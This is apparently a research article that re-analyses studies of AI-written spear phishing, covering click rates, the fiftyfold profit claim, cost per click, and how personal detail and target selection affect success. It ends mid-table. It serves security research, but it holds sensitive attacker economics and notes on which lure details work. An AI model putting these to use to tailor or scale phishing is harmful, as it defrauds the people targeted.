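Even at face value, AI's lead is small, at about five extra clicks per thousand emails. A ceiling on click rates cannot explain this, because the baseline was only 2.25%. Click rates depended far more on who received the emails than on who wrote them. AI got clicks from 54% of university volunteers who expected marketing emails, but from under 3% of employees who had practised spotting phishing.

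Results published in 2026 conflict. According to KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, researchers at Brigham Young University found that AI-written messages fooled people about 28% of the time and human-written ones 21%, an uplift of 1.3. KSL does not name the AI model or describe the human writers, so the baseline may not be expert work. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute, reports that human-crafted emails had the highest success rates in a field experiment with about 7,700 people, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). Two of the researchers work at BIFOLD.

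AI may have overtaken some human testers by early 2025, but the evidence does not show that it has overtaken experts in general. The measured ratios between AI and human click rates are all fairly close to 1. A factor of 1.24 or 1.3 is small compared with the time AI saves over tailoring each email by hand.

No published test seems to compare clicks on emails written by 2026 models with clicks on emails written by experts. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), another study from Brigham Young University, still used GPT-4o. Its 180 participants, all working adults in the US, knew that they were judging simulated phishing and said what they would do with each email. The emails contained up to four levels of personal detail, from the name of the workplace to a colleague and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that a participant would choose to open the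 link rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest.

The study had no human-written emails for comparison, and it recorded what participants said they would do, not whether they clicked. Participants explained that an email was more believable when its details fitted their job, and that wrong or vague details made them suspicious. These explanations suggest that a newer model that made fewer such mistakes could get more clicks than the 2024 tool did, especially from people whose work is hard to research online.

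## Where the claim of 50-fold profit comes from

Heiding and colleagues also used their click rates and working times to estimate how much money an attacker would make. Their preprint's abstract says that AI can increase the profitability of phishing "by up to 50 times for larger audiences", and the journal version repeats the figure for "large-scale campaigns". Neither version shows the calculation, but both list the inputs, so readers can reconstruct it. More persuasive emails can't explain the fiftyfold increase, because AI's emails got no more clicks than the expert's.

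### The model and its inputs

The paper's profit table gives the attacker's profit per hour of work. With t in minutes, the formula is:

profit per hour = (60/t)(mpq − C) − w

The second bracket is what one message earns after cash costs, and 60/t is the number of messages in an hour. The formula then subtracts w, which Heiding and colleagues set at an average wage. A profit of zero means that phishing pays the same as an average-wage job. A negative profit means that it pays less, though the attacker may still be taking in money.

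The click rates come from the experiment, and the times come from the paper's profit table, such as 30 minutes for each expert email and one minute for each automated one. The researchers took most of the other inputs from elsewhere.

| Input | Value in the preprint | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Money per success, m | $136 | An industry estimate |
| Conversion rate, q | 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9% | Online marketing: real estate (the lowest industry), the median, and food and beverages (the highest) |
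| Hourly wage, w | $34.55 or $5.47 | Average US earnings in January 2024, and average Russian earnings in 2023 |
| Cash cost, C, without AI | 1 cent | A new $1 web domain for every 100 emails, to avoid spam filters |
| Cash cost, C, with AI | 5 cents | The same cent, plus 4 cents in AI fees |

Heiding and colleagues chose Russia as the low-wage country because more spam comes from there than from anywhere else. In the journal version, they replaced the Russian wage with a global average of $2.25.

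At the median conversion rate, an automated email earns $136 × 53.8% × 2.35%, or $1.72, which leaves $1.67 after cash costs. Sixty emails an hour leave $100.26, and subtracting the US hourly wage gives a profit of $65.71. An expert email earns $1.73 and leaves $1.72, but the expert writes only two an hour. Those two leave $3.44, which becomes a loss of $31.11 after subtracting the wage. These results match the $65.7 and −$31.1 in the paper's table.

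The formula reproduces every entry in the preprint's table except those for AI with human checks. At the US wage and the median conversion rate, the table gives a profit of $7.4 an hour for that method. With the table's average of 4 minutes 24 seconds per email, the formula gives a loss of $10.8 an hour. Making $7.4 an hour would require about 24 emails an hour, but at 4:24 each an attacker has time for fewer than 14. Heiding and colleagues probably calculated an hourly profit for each email and then averaged those, which gives too much weight to the emails that took only a minute. An attacker's hourly profit is the total profit divided by the total time.

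### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from the expert email and the automated email at the median conversion rate, then changes one thing about each. The two starting rows match the preprint, and the other rows are new calculations with the same formula.

| Case | Profit per hour, US wage | Profit per hour, Russian wage |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert email** (54.2% click, 30 minutes each) | −$31.1 | −$2.0 |
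| Everyone clicks | −$28.2 | +$0.9 |
| One minute each | +$68.7 | +$97.8 |
| One 30-minute email shared by 25 people | +$51.5 | +$80.6 |
| **Automated email** (53.8% click, one minute each) | +$65.7 | +$94.8 |
| Thirty minutes each | −$31.2 | −$2.1 |
| The generic email's click rate (11.5%) | −$15.4 | +$13.7 |

Even if every recipient clicked, an expert would earn $28 an hour less from phishing than in an ordinary US job, because the expert sends only two messages an hour, worth about $3 each on average, and the job pays $34.55 an hour. At the expert's original click rate, phishing would pay better than the job only if each email took less than three minutes.

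Click rates matter much more when each message takes less time. At 30 minutes per message, an extra percentage point of clicks is worth 6 cents an hour, while at one minute it is worth $1.92. This is why the automated tool would be unprofitable at the US wage if its click rate fell to the generic email's 11.5%, since it needs about 20% to break even. At the Russian wage, even the generic email's click rate would be enough.

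The row for the shared email matters most for the comparison with AI, because the model counts 30 minutes for every copy of the expert's one email. Spreading those 30 minutes over 25 people turns a loss of $31 an hour into a profit of about $52 an hour, not far below AI's. With 30 or more recipients, the expert's email would be more profitable than AI's, as long as its click rate held up.

The generic email has the same problem. The model counts 15 minutes of labour per recipient, although the same message went to 26 people. If the 15 minutes were spread over those 26, the email would make a profit of about $3 an hour at the US wage instead of a loss of $33. If they were spread over 1,000 people, the profit would be $1,400 an hour, which is absurd because no mass mailing gets clicks from 11.5% of the people on its list. The model therefore combines the click rate of a small, well-aimed mailing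 with the labour cost of writing to people one by one.

### Fifty-five, probably rounded down

The claim that AI makes phishing "up to 50 times" as profitable almost certainly comes from one comparison in the preprint's table. At the highest conversion rate and the Russian wage, the expert makes $6.1 an hour and the automated tool makes $338.6, about 55 times as much. The comparison needs a positive profit without AI, and this is the only one in the table.

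With the lower wage in the journal version, phishing without AI is profitable in three cases. None of them gives a ratio of 50. (The ratios below use unrounded profits.)

| Version | Conversion rate | Compared with | Profit per hour without AI | Profit per hour with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 7.9% | Expert email | $6.1 | $338.6 | 55 |
| Journal | 7.9% | Expert email | $9.4 | $341.9 | 36 |
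| Journal | 2.35% | Expert email | $1.2 | $98.0 | 82 |
| Journal | 7.9% | Generic email | $2.7 | $341.9 | 128 |

The headline figure stayed the same, although the journal version's own table now supports anything from 36 to 128.

The ratios vary so widely because the profits without AI are close to zero. In the preprint's case, the expert brings in $11.62 an hour after cash costs and gives up a wage of $5.47. If the wage were zero, AI would be 30 times as profitable. If it were $11, the expert's profit would shrink to 62 cents and AI would be about 540 times as profitable. At $11.62, the expert's profit would be zero and the ratio infinite. At each of these wages, the AI attacker would earn $332 an hour more than the expert. The small sample adds uncertainty. The confidence interval for the expert's click rate runs from 35% to 72%, and this alone would put the ratio anywhere from about 170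 at the lowest click rate to 34 at the highest.

The factor of 30 is more informative because it compares what an hour of work brings in before the wage is subtracted. It is almost exactly the ratio between the two assumed times, 30 minutes and one minute. The click rates don't affect it, and AI's higher cash cost hardly does. The fiftyfold claim is therefore about speed, and it depends on the researchers entering one minute for a tool that needed no human time. If they had entered two minutes, the 55 would have been 27.

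Although the claim mentions "larger audiences", it cannot come from the paper's graph of total profit for target groups of different sizes, which includes the cost of building the tool. For the same high-conversion case, AI makes $5.64 per target and the expert $3.07, so from any one list of targets, however long, AI can make at most 1.84 times as much money as the expert. With the journal version's wage, the limit is 1.22.

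AI's much larger advantage per hour comes from working through the list faster. With 1,000 targets, the tool would make about $5,600 in 17 hours, before development costs, and the expert about $3,100 in 500 hours. An attacker needs a steady supply of new targets to turn the time saved into 50 times the profit. One way to get a ratio of 50 that depends on audience size is to subtract the cost of building the tool from AI's hourly profit. The ratio of AI's hourly profit to the expert's then starts below zero and rises towards 55 as the campaign grows, passing 50 at about 31,000 messages. Heiding and colleagues do not describe such a calculation, so the match may be a coincidence.

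### How many targets would pay for the tool

Based on their own project, Heiding and colleagues estimated that an AI phishing tool takes 260 hours to build, or five hours a week for a year. They valued those hours at $62 each, the average pay of a machine learning engineer, for a total of $16,120. They then divided that cost by the profit per target. At the Russian wage, the tool pays for itself after 2,859 targets with the high conversion rate, 10,213 with the median and 54,123 with the low one. The journal version's lower wage changes these to 2,832, 9,878 and 45,860, although its discussion section still gives 2,859.

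At these list sizes, an attacker would earn as much as in an ordinary job. The sizes do not apply to an attacker who could earn the US wage. At that wage and the low conversion rate, an attacker using the tool loses 19 cents on every message, so no list is long enough to break even.

Heiding and colleagues write that AI is more profitable than the expert for groups of around 5,000 people, whatever the conversion rate. Their inputs give a slightly higher threshold of about 6,200. The conversion rate barely matters because both methods get almost the same clicks, so the tool has to pay for itself through saved labour. Each message saves 29 minutes, worth $2.64 at the Russian wage, and costs an extra four cents. The journal version uses a wage of $2.25 an hour, which reduces the value of the saved labour to $1.09 per message. That raises the threshold to more than 15,000 targets, although the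 journal text still gives it as "around 5000".

The break-even sizes are proportional to the cost of building the tool. In the journal version, Heiding and colleagues consider what would happen if development cost twice as much, and describe the doubling from about 2,800 targets to 5,600 as a modest increase. But the cost is now more likely to be below their 2024 estimate of $16,120 than above it, because AI has since taken over much of the work of programming. They also valued the builder's time at an American engineer's rate, $62 an hour, but the attacker's at a Russian rate, $5.47.

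| Cost of the tool | Break-even, q = 7.9% | Break-even, q = 2.35% | Break-even, q = 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,120 (260 hours at $62) | 2,859 | 10,213 | 54,123 |
| $1,612 (26 hours at $62) | 286 | 1,021 | 5,412 |
| $1,422 (260 hours at $5.47) | 252 | 901 | 4,775 |
| $496 (one 8-hour day at $62) | 88 | 314 | 1,665 |

Only the first row is from the paper. The 26 hours and the single day are assumptions, since no source here measures how long the job would take with current coding tools.

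An attacker may not need to build anything. Criminals already sell ready-made kits for setting up phishing websites, which, according to *Sunrise to Sunset*, require no technical knowledge. If someone sold an email-tailoring tool in the same way, 100 buyers could cover the $16,120 development cost by paying about $161 each. Each buyer would then break even after 29, 102 or 541 targets, so the development cost would no longer deter an attacker with a list the size of a large company's staff. The attacker's decision would depend instead on whether each message makes money, which depends on the least certain inputs.

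### The $136 payoff

Heiding and colleagues took the $136 from a web page of phishing statistics. The figure almost certainly comes from complaints made to the FBI in 2021. Trusted Reviews' *These are the FBI’s top online crimes* lists 323,972 complaints that year about phishing and its phone and text-message variants, with $44,213,707 in losses, or $136 per complaint. Comparitech's *State of phishing* lists the same average for 2021, along with $225 for 2020 and $504 for 2019.

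The model should use the attacker's gain from a successful attack, which differs from the average reported loss. People can report a phishing attempt that cost them nothing, and each such report lowers the average. The model then multiplies this average by the conversion rate, so it may count failed attempts twice. But the average could also overstate the attacker's gain, because people who lose a lot may be more likely to complain than people who lose a little, and a thief does not keep everything a victim loses.

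The average loss per complaint is also unstable. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing, with losses of $215.8 million. That is about $1,127 per complaint, more than eight times the 2021 average. Part of the change is in who complains. Strozniak (2026), in *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025*, notes that complaints fell from nearly 300,000 in 2023 to 193,000 in 2024.

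Heiding and colleagues call their payoff conservative and write that profits would grow in proportion to it, but only revenue would, because the wage stays the same. At $1,127 per success, with the high conversion rate and the Russian wage, the expert's profit rises from $6 an hour to $91, and AI's from $339 to about $2,870. The ratio between them falls from 55 to 32. As the payoff grows, the wage matters less, and the ratio approaches the thirtyfold difference in speed.

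Some phishing leads to much larger thefts. The FBI counts business email compromise, in which criminals trick companies into sending them payments, as a separate crime. Losses in the 24,768 complaints from 2025 totaled $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. The average wire transfer these criminals requested was $83,099 in the second quarter of 2025 and $48,115 in the third, according to the *Phishing Activity Trends Reports* from APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing.

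With payoffs of that size, the click rate matters more than the time spent. At $136 per success and the median conversion rate, one extra percentage point of clicks is worth about three cents per message, while half an hour of work at the US wage costs $17. At $123,000 per success, the extra point would be worth $29. That assumes the same share of clicks would pay off, which is doubtful for a fraud that requires a company to approve a large payment.

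### The conversion rate and the work after the click

Heiding and colleagues consider the conversion rate their most uncertain input. They lacked data on crime, so they used the share of visitors to legitimate websites who do what the site's owner wants, such as buying something.

*Sunrise to Sunset* found that 7.42% of visitors to real phishing sites suffered fraud, which is close to the model's high value of 7.9%. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could not identify more than half of the traffic as either known visitors or automated crawlers, according to PhishingBox's *New research finds that 7.42 percent of victims who visit phishing sites*.

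But those visitors had followed links to imitations of a financial company where they held accounts, so a stolen password gave direct access to money. A click on a list of research projects, like the one in the expert email, doesn't lead to money as directly. The people who click may also differ. A crude email mostly attracts clicks from people who are easy to deceive, while an email that more than half of recipients click on also draws in cautious people, who may stop when asked for their password. If so, a higher click rate would come with a lower conversion rate, but the model uses the same conversion rate for every kind of email.

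At the US wage, the automated tool is profitable if more than about 0.85% of clicks pay off, while the expert would need 23.5%. At the Russian wage, the thresholds are 0.2% and 3.7%. The automated tool could therefore be profitable even if the estimated share of clicks that pay off is much too high, at least as long as the attacker has no more work to do after the click.

The model leaves out the follow-up work that a click usually requires. *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, the researchers' online summary of the paper, names the stage after the click as a subject for future research. One can include this work by multiplying the follow-up time per click by the click rate and adding the result to the time per message. For the automated tool at the US wage and the median conversion rate, the profit disappears once each click requires more than about three and a half minutes of work.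 That equals about two and a half hours for each victim who pays, which is not much time to get into an account, move the money and deal with everyone who clicked but never paid.

PhishingBox reports that fraudulent transactions occurred an average of 5.19 days after victims entered their details. This delay does not measure how many hours anyone worked.

Follow-up work also reduces AI's advantage. The table shows this for the high-conversion case at the Russian wage, the source of the 50-fold claim, assuming that a person does all the follow-up.

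| Follow-up work per click | Expert's profit per hour | AI's profit per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.15 | $338.64 | 55 |
| 10 minutes | $4.37 | $48.43 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | $2.07 | $14.59 | 7 |
| 60 minutes | $0.11 | $4.86 | 45 |

If each click requires ten minutes of follow-up, the hourly profit from using AI falls by 86%. If it requires a full hour, an attacker using AI makes less than $5 an hour more than an ordinary job would pay, but the ratio of AI profit to the expert's profit rises back to 45 because the expert makes almost nothing above ordinary pay. More of the original profit would remain if AI could also do the follow-up, but the experiment ended at the click and did not test that.

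## The university field experiment: fewer clicks than an expert, at three cents an email

Czybik and colleagues tested AI-tailored emails against emails that a person had researched and written for each recipient, a comparison missing from the 2024 experiment. Their experiment was much larger and targeted the staff of TU Braunschweig, a technical university in Germany. Their software looked up thousands of employees on the web and wrote each of them an email for about three cents, and a researcher did the same job by hand for 100 others. Everyone else got one of two generic emails. The AI-tailored emails succeeded more often than the cheap generic emails but less often than the expensive ones tailored by hand.

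### Who got which email

The researchers built their experiment into one of the phishing exercises that the university's security office regularly runs. The 7,741 participants included academics, administrators, technicians and working students, and could not opt out. The researchers found public information on the web for 4,010 of their email addresses (52%) and none for the other 3,731.

- **Tailored by AI (3,310 people with public information).** The software put each address into a search engine, read the top five results, wrote a profile of the person, picked a plausible sender from a list of invented ones and wrote the email. Most of these emails were about university business, such as conferences and research collaborations.
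- **Tailored by hand (100 people with public information).** A senior researcher with expertise in phishing spent five minutes per person reading five websites and two minutes writing. The choice of senders was the same as the software's.
- **Generic, by AI (2,165 people).** OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted three emails, and the researchers chose an invitation to a survey about communication within the university.
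- **Generic, by humans (2,166 people).** This was a password-reset message for the university's file-sharing service, adapted from a template used in earlier exercises.

All staff knew an exercise was coming. A week before the first phishing emails, they got a message with training material that told them to delete anything suspicious and not to click, even if they thought an email was part of the exercise. The phishing emails went out over two weeks.

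The university also exempted the sending server from its spam filter, so the click rates do not include losses to filtering. The exemption may have made little difference to individual emails, since Czybik and colleagues report that the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when exposed to their attacks. A real campaign of this size would be easier to spot than a single email, and the researchers note that the filter could have caught theirs by its sender names.

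The researchers ran open AI models on their own hardware, both because the university wanted staff data kept private and because they were imitating a criminal who avoids leaving traces with an AI company. The models were small even for their time, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers gave the email-writing model some extra training on fictional examples from GPT-4o. In a small trial with consenting volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models, but the researchers did not measure whether better profiles led to more clicks.

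A stronger model might help more with researching the recipients than with writing the emails. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a thesis from Utrecht University, describes a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm, with emails based on demographic and occupational data about the recipients. Emails by GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did not differ significantly in effectiveness. In Braunschweig, the models also had to work out who each person was from five web pages, and Czybik and colleagues consider the quality of the resulting profiles the main weakness of their system.

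### Less than half the expert's click rate

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate as reported | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Tailored by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Generic, by humans | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues write that they calculated click rates from delivered emails, and they did so for three of the groups. But the 10.0% for AI is 330 clicks divided by the 3,310 emails sent. Dividing by delivered emails would give 10.4%, so the reported rate slightly understates how well AI did.

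The expert's emails were 2.4 times as likely as AI's to get a click, or 2.3 times with the corrected rate. AI's efficacy uplift over the expert is therefore about 0.43, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.62. The comparison is sound because the researchers picked the expert's 100 recipients at random from the people with public information. Although 100 is a small group, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, since the interval for the expert's click rate runs from 17% to 34%, well above AI's.

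The expert had no better sources than the software, so the advantage must have come from choosing the right facts and using them better, and perhaps also from familiarity. The expert was an academic writing to fellow university employees, and probably knew which invitations they would take seriously. A criminal with seven minutes per target might not do as well.

Czybik and colleagues treat the expert's 24.2% as an upper bound on what better models could achieve. I see no reason to, because the expert was one researcher working under time pressure, and a person or a model with more time could do better.

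The result looks very different from the one in 2024, when AI and the expert both got clicks from 54% of recipients. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues compared individually tailored AI emails with one shared expert email, while in Braunschweig both AI and the expert tailored every email, using the same kind of search results. The 2024 tool also used much stronger models. Because both the expert baseline and the AI differed, we can't tell from these two experiments how much each difference contributed.

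### Why "almost triple" is too high

According to the paper's abstract, AI tailoring "almost triples" the click rate of generic phishing. Elsewhere, Czybik and colleagues put the increase at a factor of 2.74, while BIFOLD's news page *AI Goes Phishing* puts it at 2.4. The figures differ because they include different groups.

The 2.74 figure comes from dividing the click rate for all tailored emails (10.8%) by the rate for all generic ones (3.9%). The tailored emails include 100 written by the expert, which drew 24 clicks and raised the average. Without them, the ratio is 2.6. BIFOLD's 2.4 matches AI's reported 10.0% divided by the 4.1% for the human-written generic email. By coincidence, the expert's click rate was also 2.4 times AI's.

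A more serious problem with both figures is that the people who got tailored emails differed from most of those who got generic ones. Tailoring requires public information about the recipient, so it was available for everyone in the tailored groups, but not for 86% of the people who got a generic email. People without public information may be less likely to click on anything. Some of their accounts may be inactive, for example, and a larger share of the emails sent to them could not be delivered.

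Fortunately, the researchers planned for this. They randomly selected 600 of the people with public information and sent them the generic emails, half of them the AI version and half the human one. An appendix gives the results. Of the 547 generic emails that reached these people, 32 got a click, which is 5.9%. Among people without public information, the rate was only 3.6%. (The appendix prints 6.0% and 4.7% for the two generic emails in the randomised group, but those figures again divide by emails sent. The rates per delivered email are 6.8% and 4.9%.)

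| Baseline | Baseline click rate | Efficacy uplift of AI tailoring | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic emails, all recipients | 3.9% | 2.6 | 2.2–3.2 |
| Generic emails, people with public information | 5.9% | 1.8 | 1.2–2.5 |
| – human version only | 4.9% | 2.1 | 1.2–3.5 |
| – AI version only | 6.8% | 1.5 | 1.0–2.4 |
| Emails tailored by hand | 24.2% | 0.43 | 0.30–0.62 |

Among comparable people, AI tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. About a third of the apparent advantage came from differences in who received the emails. When tailored emails are compared with AI's own generic email, the interval for the ratio of click rates just includes 1, so this comparison does not establish that tailoring helped, and the randomised groups were too small to settle the question.

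Even the figure of 1.8 depends on which two generic emails the researchers used. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran ten simulated phishing campaigns on more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation. According to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*, the share of employees who fell for them ranged from 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. The best lure was 17 times as effective as the worst, a much larger difference than any that AI tailoring made in Braunschweig. Braunschweig's human-written generic email was also about a password, like the weakest of the ten.

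The university's own records support the same conclusion. In its 2024 exercises, a password email for academic staff got a click rate of 5.3% and one for everybody else got 7.0%, for a combined rate of 6.0%. Against that baseline, AI tailoring would have had an uplift of 1.7.

BIFOLD argues that the true effect is probably larger than the experiment found, because the staff had training and advance warning and the models were simple. Without the warning, people would probably click more on all four emails, but the ratio between the click rates could move either way. Training material may help people more against a familiar password-reset scam than against a personal invitation to a conference. If so, the warning made AI's lead over the generic email larger than it would be among unsuspecting people. The simplicity of the models is a better argument, because stronger models would improve the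 tailored emails but not the generic one, which a human wrote.

### What each click cost

Writing 100 emails by hand took 11 hours and 40 minutes, or seven minutes each. The software prepared 4,010 emails in about 50 hours on one graphics processor, or 45 seconds each, and spent almost 60% of that time on reading web pages and writing profiles. Czybik and colleagues estimate that renting the processor would cost about $100. Web searches cost another $20, which brings the total to three cents per email. (Their introduction gives a budget of $150 for 3,310 emails, which would be four and a half cents each.)

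The researchers describe the software as nearly nine times as fast as the expert, at 45 seconds per email instead of seven minutes. Even with its lower click rate, one processor would get about 3.8 times as many clicks as the expert in the same number of hours. But these ratios compare machine time with human time. The attacker's labour falls from seven minutes per email to almost none, because nobody has to be present while the software runs. Ten rented processors would also produce ten times as many emails at the same cost per email.

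The formula (wt + C)/p converts these figures into a cost per click in dollars. The wages below are the US, Russian and global averages from the fiftyfold profit estimate.

| Value of an hour | Cost per click, by hand | Cost per click, by AI | By hand ÷ by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34.55 | $16.70 | $0.30 | 56 |
| $5.47 | $2.60 | $0.30 | 8.8 |
| $2.25 | $1.10 | $0.30 | 3.6 |

The software is cheaper in every row even though its emails are less than half as effective. The savings grow with the value of the attacker's time, which raises the cost of writing by hand but not the cost of computing. Only an attacker whose time was worth less than about 62 cents an hour would get cheaper clicks by hand.

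The cost of 30 cents per click applies only if nobody reads the emails before they go out. Czybik and colleagues read them all as an ethical precaution and removed four. In the 2024 experiment, checking an email that needed no changes took about a minute. At the US wage, spending that minute on every email would raise the cost to about $6 per click, twenty times as much. Since only four emails were bad enough to remove, an attacker would have little reason to check.

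The estimate also leaves out the web domains, the mail server and the work of building the software. Czybik and colleagues call the technical effort moderate but do not say how long it took. If it took 260 hours, the estimate from the 2024 project, the attacker would have to email about 5,400 people to match the 2.1 clicks per working hour from writing by hand. The Braunschweig campaign sent 3,310 tailored AI emails, which would be too few. A second campaign of the same size would bring the total past 5,400, and the first alone might be enough if the software were built with current coding tools.

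A better model would hardly change the cost per click in absolute terms. If AI matched the expert's click rate at the same three cents per email, a click would cost 12 cents instead of 30. That would save 18 cents, while automating the work already saves more than $16 per click at the US wage. Even if the better model cost ten times as much to run, a click would cost only about $1.24.

### One list of 3,310 people

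When the list of targets is fixed, the expert's higher click rate matters much more. The next table shows each method's result for the 3,310 people who got AI-tailored emails. The AI result was measured, and the other two are projected from the smaller groups.

| Method | Clicks | Working time | Cost at $34.55 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generic email | About 177 | Writing one email | Close to zero |
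| Tailored by AI | 330 | None per email | About $100 |
| Tailored by hand | About 800 | 386 hours | About $13,300 |

Writing to everyone by hand would take one person almost ten weeks of full-time work and bring in about 470 more clicks than the software did. Given the confidence interval for the expert's click rate, the expert's emails could get anywhere from about 560 to 1,110 clicks in total. These estimates assume that the 3,310th email would be as good as the first hundred, which seems optimistic.

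Moving from the generic email to AI tailoring costs about 65 cents for each additional click. Moving from AI to the expert costs about $28 for each additional click at the US wage, $4.30 at the Russian wage and $1.60 at the global average. Under the 2024 profit model, with its median conversion rate, a click is worth about $3.20. AI tailoring is therefore the best choice for an attacker who could earn the US or Russian wage. An attacker who could earn only the global average of $2.25 an hour would make more money from this list by writing every email by hand.

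$28 is not much for a criminal after larger sums. If a click at the university were worth $100 on average, the expert's extra clicks would bring in about $47,000 for about $13,000 of labour. Replacing the expert with the software would then save almost all the labour but leave the attacker worse off.

An attacker could make up for AI's lower click rate by emailing more people. About 8,000 tailored emails, costing $240, would produce the expert's 800 clicks. But the researchers found public information for only 4,010 people at this university, so the attacker would have to find more targets elsewhere and get all the emails delivered.

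### Longer profiles, fewer clicks

Czybik and colleagues found that people with more public information were harder to deceive, the opposite of what we would expect if personal details make an email more convincing. They sorted the people with public information into three roughly equal groups by the length of each person's AI-written profile. About 200 people in each group got a generic email instead of a personalized one.

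| Length of profile | Click rate, tailored by AI | Click rate, generic emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | 12.7% | 5.5% | 2.3 |
| Middle third | 12.1% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| Longest third | 6.3% | 5.5% | 1.2 |

People with the longest profiles clicked on AI-tailored emails barely more often than on generic ones. They do not seem to be more careful in general, because they clicked on generic emails about as often as the others did. But each generic rate rests on only 10 to 12 clicks, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. They may also be wary of particular lures. People with a long public record at a university are often senior academics, who probably get plenty of unwanted conference invitations.

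Czybik and colleagues attribute the drop in clicks to how the models handled longer inputs. They say that when there was little information, the profile stayed close to the source's wording and the email reused those few facts, but when there was a lot, the models paraphrased more and the emails drifted from the person's actual work. The measured differences, however, are mostly small. The typical email reused 18% of the words in a short or medium profile and 17% of those in a long one, which can hardly explain why the click rate halved. The profiles differed more clearly in how closely they followed their sources, though a summary of a longer text naturally repeats a smaller share of it.

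Another possibility is that long profiles contained more mistakes. Czybik and colleagues say the models sometimes mixed up people with similar names, but they do not report how often this happened in each group. *Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), a master's thesis from Milan, shows how much such mix-ups can reduce an email's relevance. Maroni's software started from an email address, searched for the person's social media accounts and chose a topic for the email. In tests, 85.5% of the topics suited the accounts the software had found, but only 50.5% suited the real person.

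Maroni then sent tailored emails to 28 students. Seven of the 14 who got a relevant topic clicked, compared with one of the other 14, a gap that chance would rarely produce. None of the five students addressed by the wrong name clicked, but with so few people, that would happen about one time in six even if names made no difference. Two students wrote back to point out errors. The thesis also reports a click rate of 28.6% for tailored emails and 3.6% for a generic one. That eightfold difference is hard to trust, because the first group had volunteered through a form and the second came from a university mailing list three weeks later.

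More research on a target may also be wasted because so little of it reaches the email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), which based its evaluation on Instagram posts, found that most of the useful information about a person came from roughly the first five posts. A typical set of posts mentioned eight or nine names of people, places or organisations, but the emails used only one or two details specific to the person, and the models invented most of the rest.

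Francia and colleagues tested the value of extra detail more directly, by varying it for the same people. Their participants typed in the facts about their jobs themselves, so the software could not confuse them with somebody else. The share of emails whose link they said they would open went up in steps:

| Details available to the AI | Said they would open the link |
|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% |
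| Plus name and job title | 36.4% |
| Plus job responsibilities | 36.3% |
| Plus a colleague and a shared project | 43.0% |

Only the last level was clearly better than the first. A name and job title may have helped a little, and adding responsibilities made no further difference. These results are stated intentions, not clicks, but they suggest that the kind of detail matters more than the amount. For many workers, an employer and job title are easy to find on the web, but the name of a colleague on a current project is not. University researchers are an exception because they publish their projects and list their co-authors.

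The two studies are compatible because Francia and colleagues measured what accurate details add when the AI has to use them, while in Braunschweig the models selected which details to treat as true and which to mention. Even in the survey, a third of the comments about personal details were negative. The Utrecht thesis found a similar limit in its field test, where emails tailored to the organisation got more people to do what was asked than emails tailored to the individual.

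Accurate details may also help an attacker by making recipients less likely to report the email, an effect that click rates don't measure. When Francia's participants chose not to open the link, the share of responses in which they said they would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share in which they said they would simply delete it rose. With fewer reports, a security team would have less warning, and other recipients would have more time to click.

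## Mass and targeted attacks: an economic model and what cheap tailoring changes

In the university field experiment, tailoring an email by hand took seven minutes, worth about $4 at the average US wage, while the software did it for three cents. That saving could make existing campaigns cheaper and also make it profitable to target some of the many people who have never received a tailored attack because the expected return was less than $4.

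### Why most people escape tailored attacks

Close to two billion people used the internet in 2010, and many neglected even basic security, yet only a small fraction came to harm each year. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley attributed this to how attackers' costs grow with the number of people they attack. A mass attack costs little more when it reaches more people, so the attacker has no reason to leave anyone out. An attacker who spends effort on each target reaches far fewer people and has to take more from each one.

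Targeting is worth the extra effort only if some people have much more to steal than others and the attacker can identify them. Herley argued that wealth and fame suit the targeted attacker because a few people have most of both. Herley's figure for the share of Americans with above-average wealth, under 2%, looks too low, but the argument needs only a small minority. Attacking anyone else lowers the average take, so the targeted attacker ignores almost everyone.

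In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) note that a dog's name may occasionally give access to its owner's bank account. Finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. At seven minutes per person and the US wage, the search would cost about $4 million. At three cents per person, it would cost $30,000, and a modest number of compromised accounts might cover that.

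### When a person is worth attacking

An attacker makes money on a message, on average, if the expected takings exceed the cost:

mpq > wt + C

Here m is the money from one success, and pq is the share of messages that end in a gain. The smallest amount worth pursuing is the cost per message divided by that share, (wt + C)/pq. Suppose that 10% of recipients click and 2% of clicks pay off, so one message in 500 succeeds. If each message costs $4, only people who would lose at least $2,000 are worth attacking, but if it costs three cents, the threshold falls to $15.

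The number of people between those two thresholds depends on how value is distributed. In a hypothetical list of a million people, everyone has at least $10 that a thief could get, half have at least $20, a quarter have at least $40, and so on up to one person with $10 million. This is a power law, the kind of distribution Herley had in mind.

| | $4 per message | 3 cents per message |
|---|---|---|
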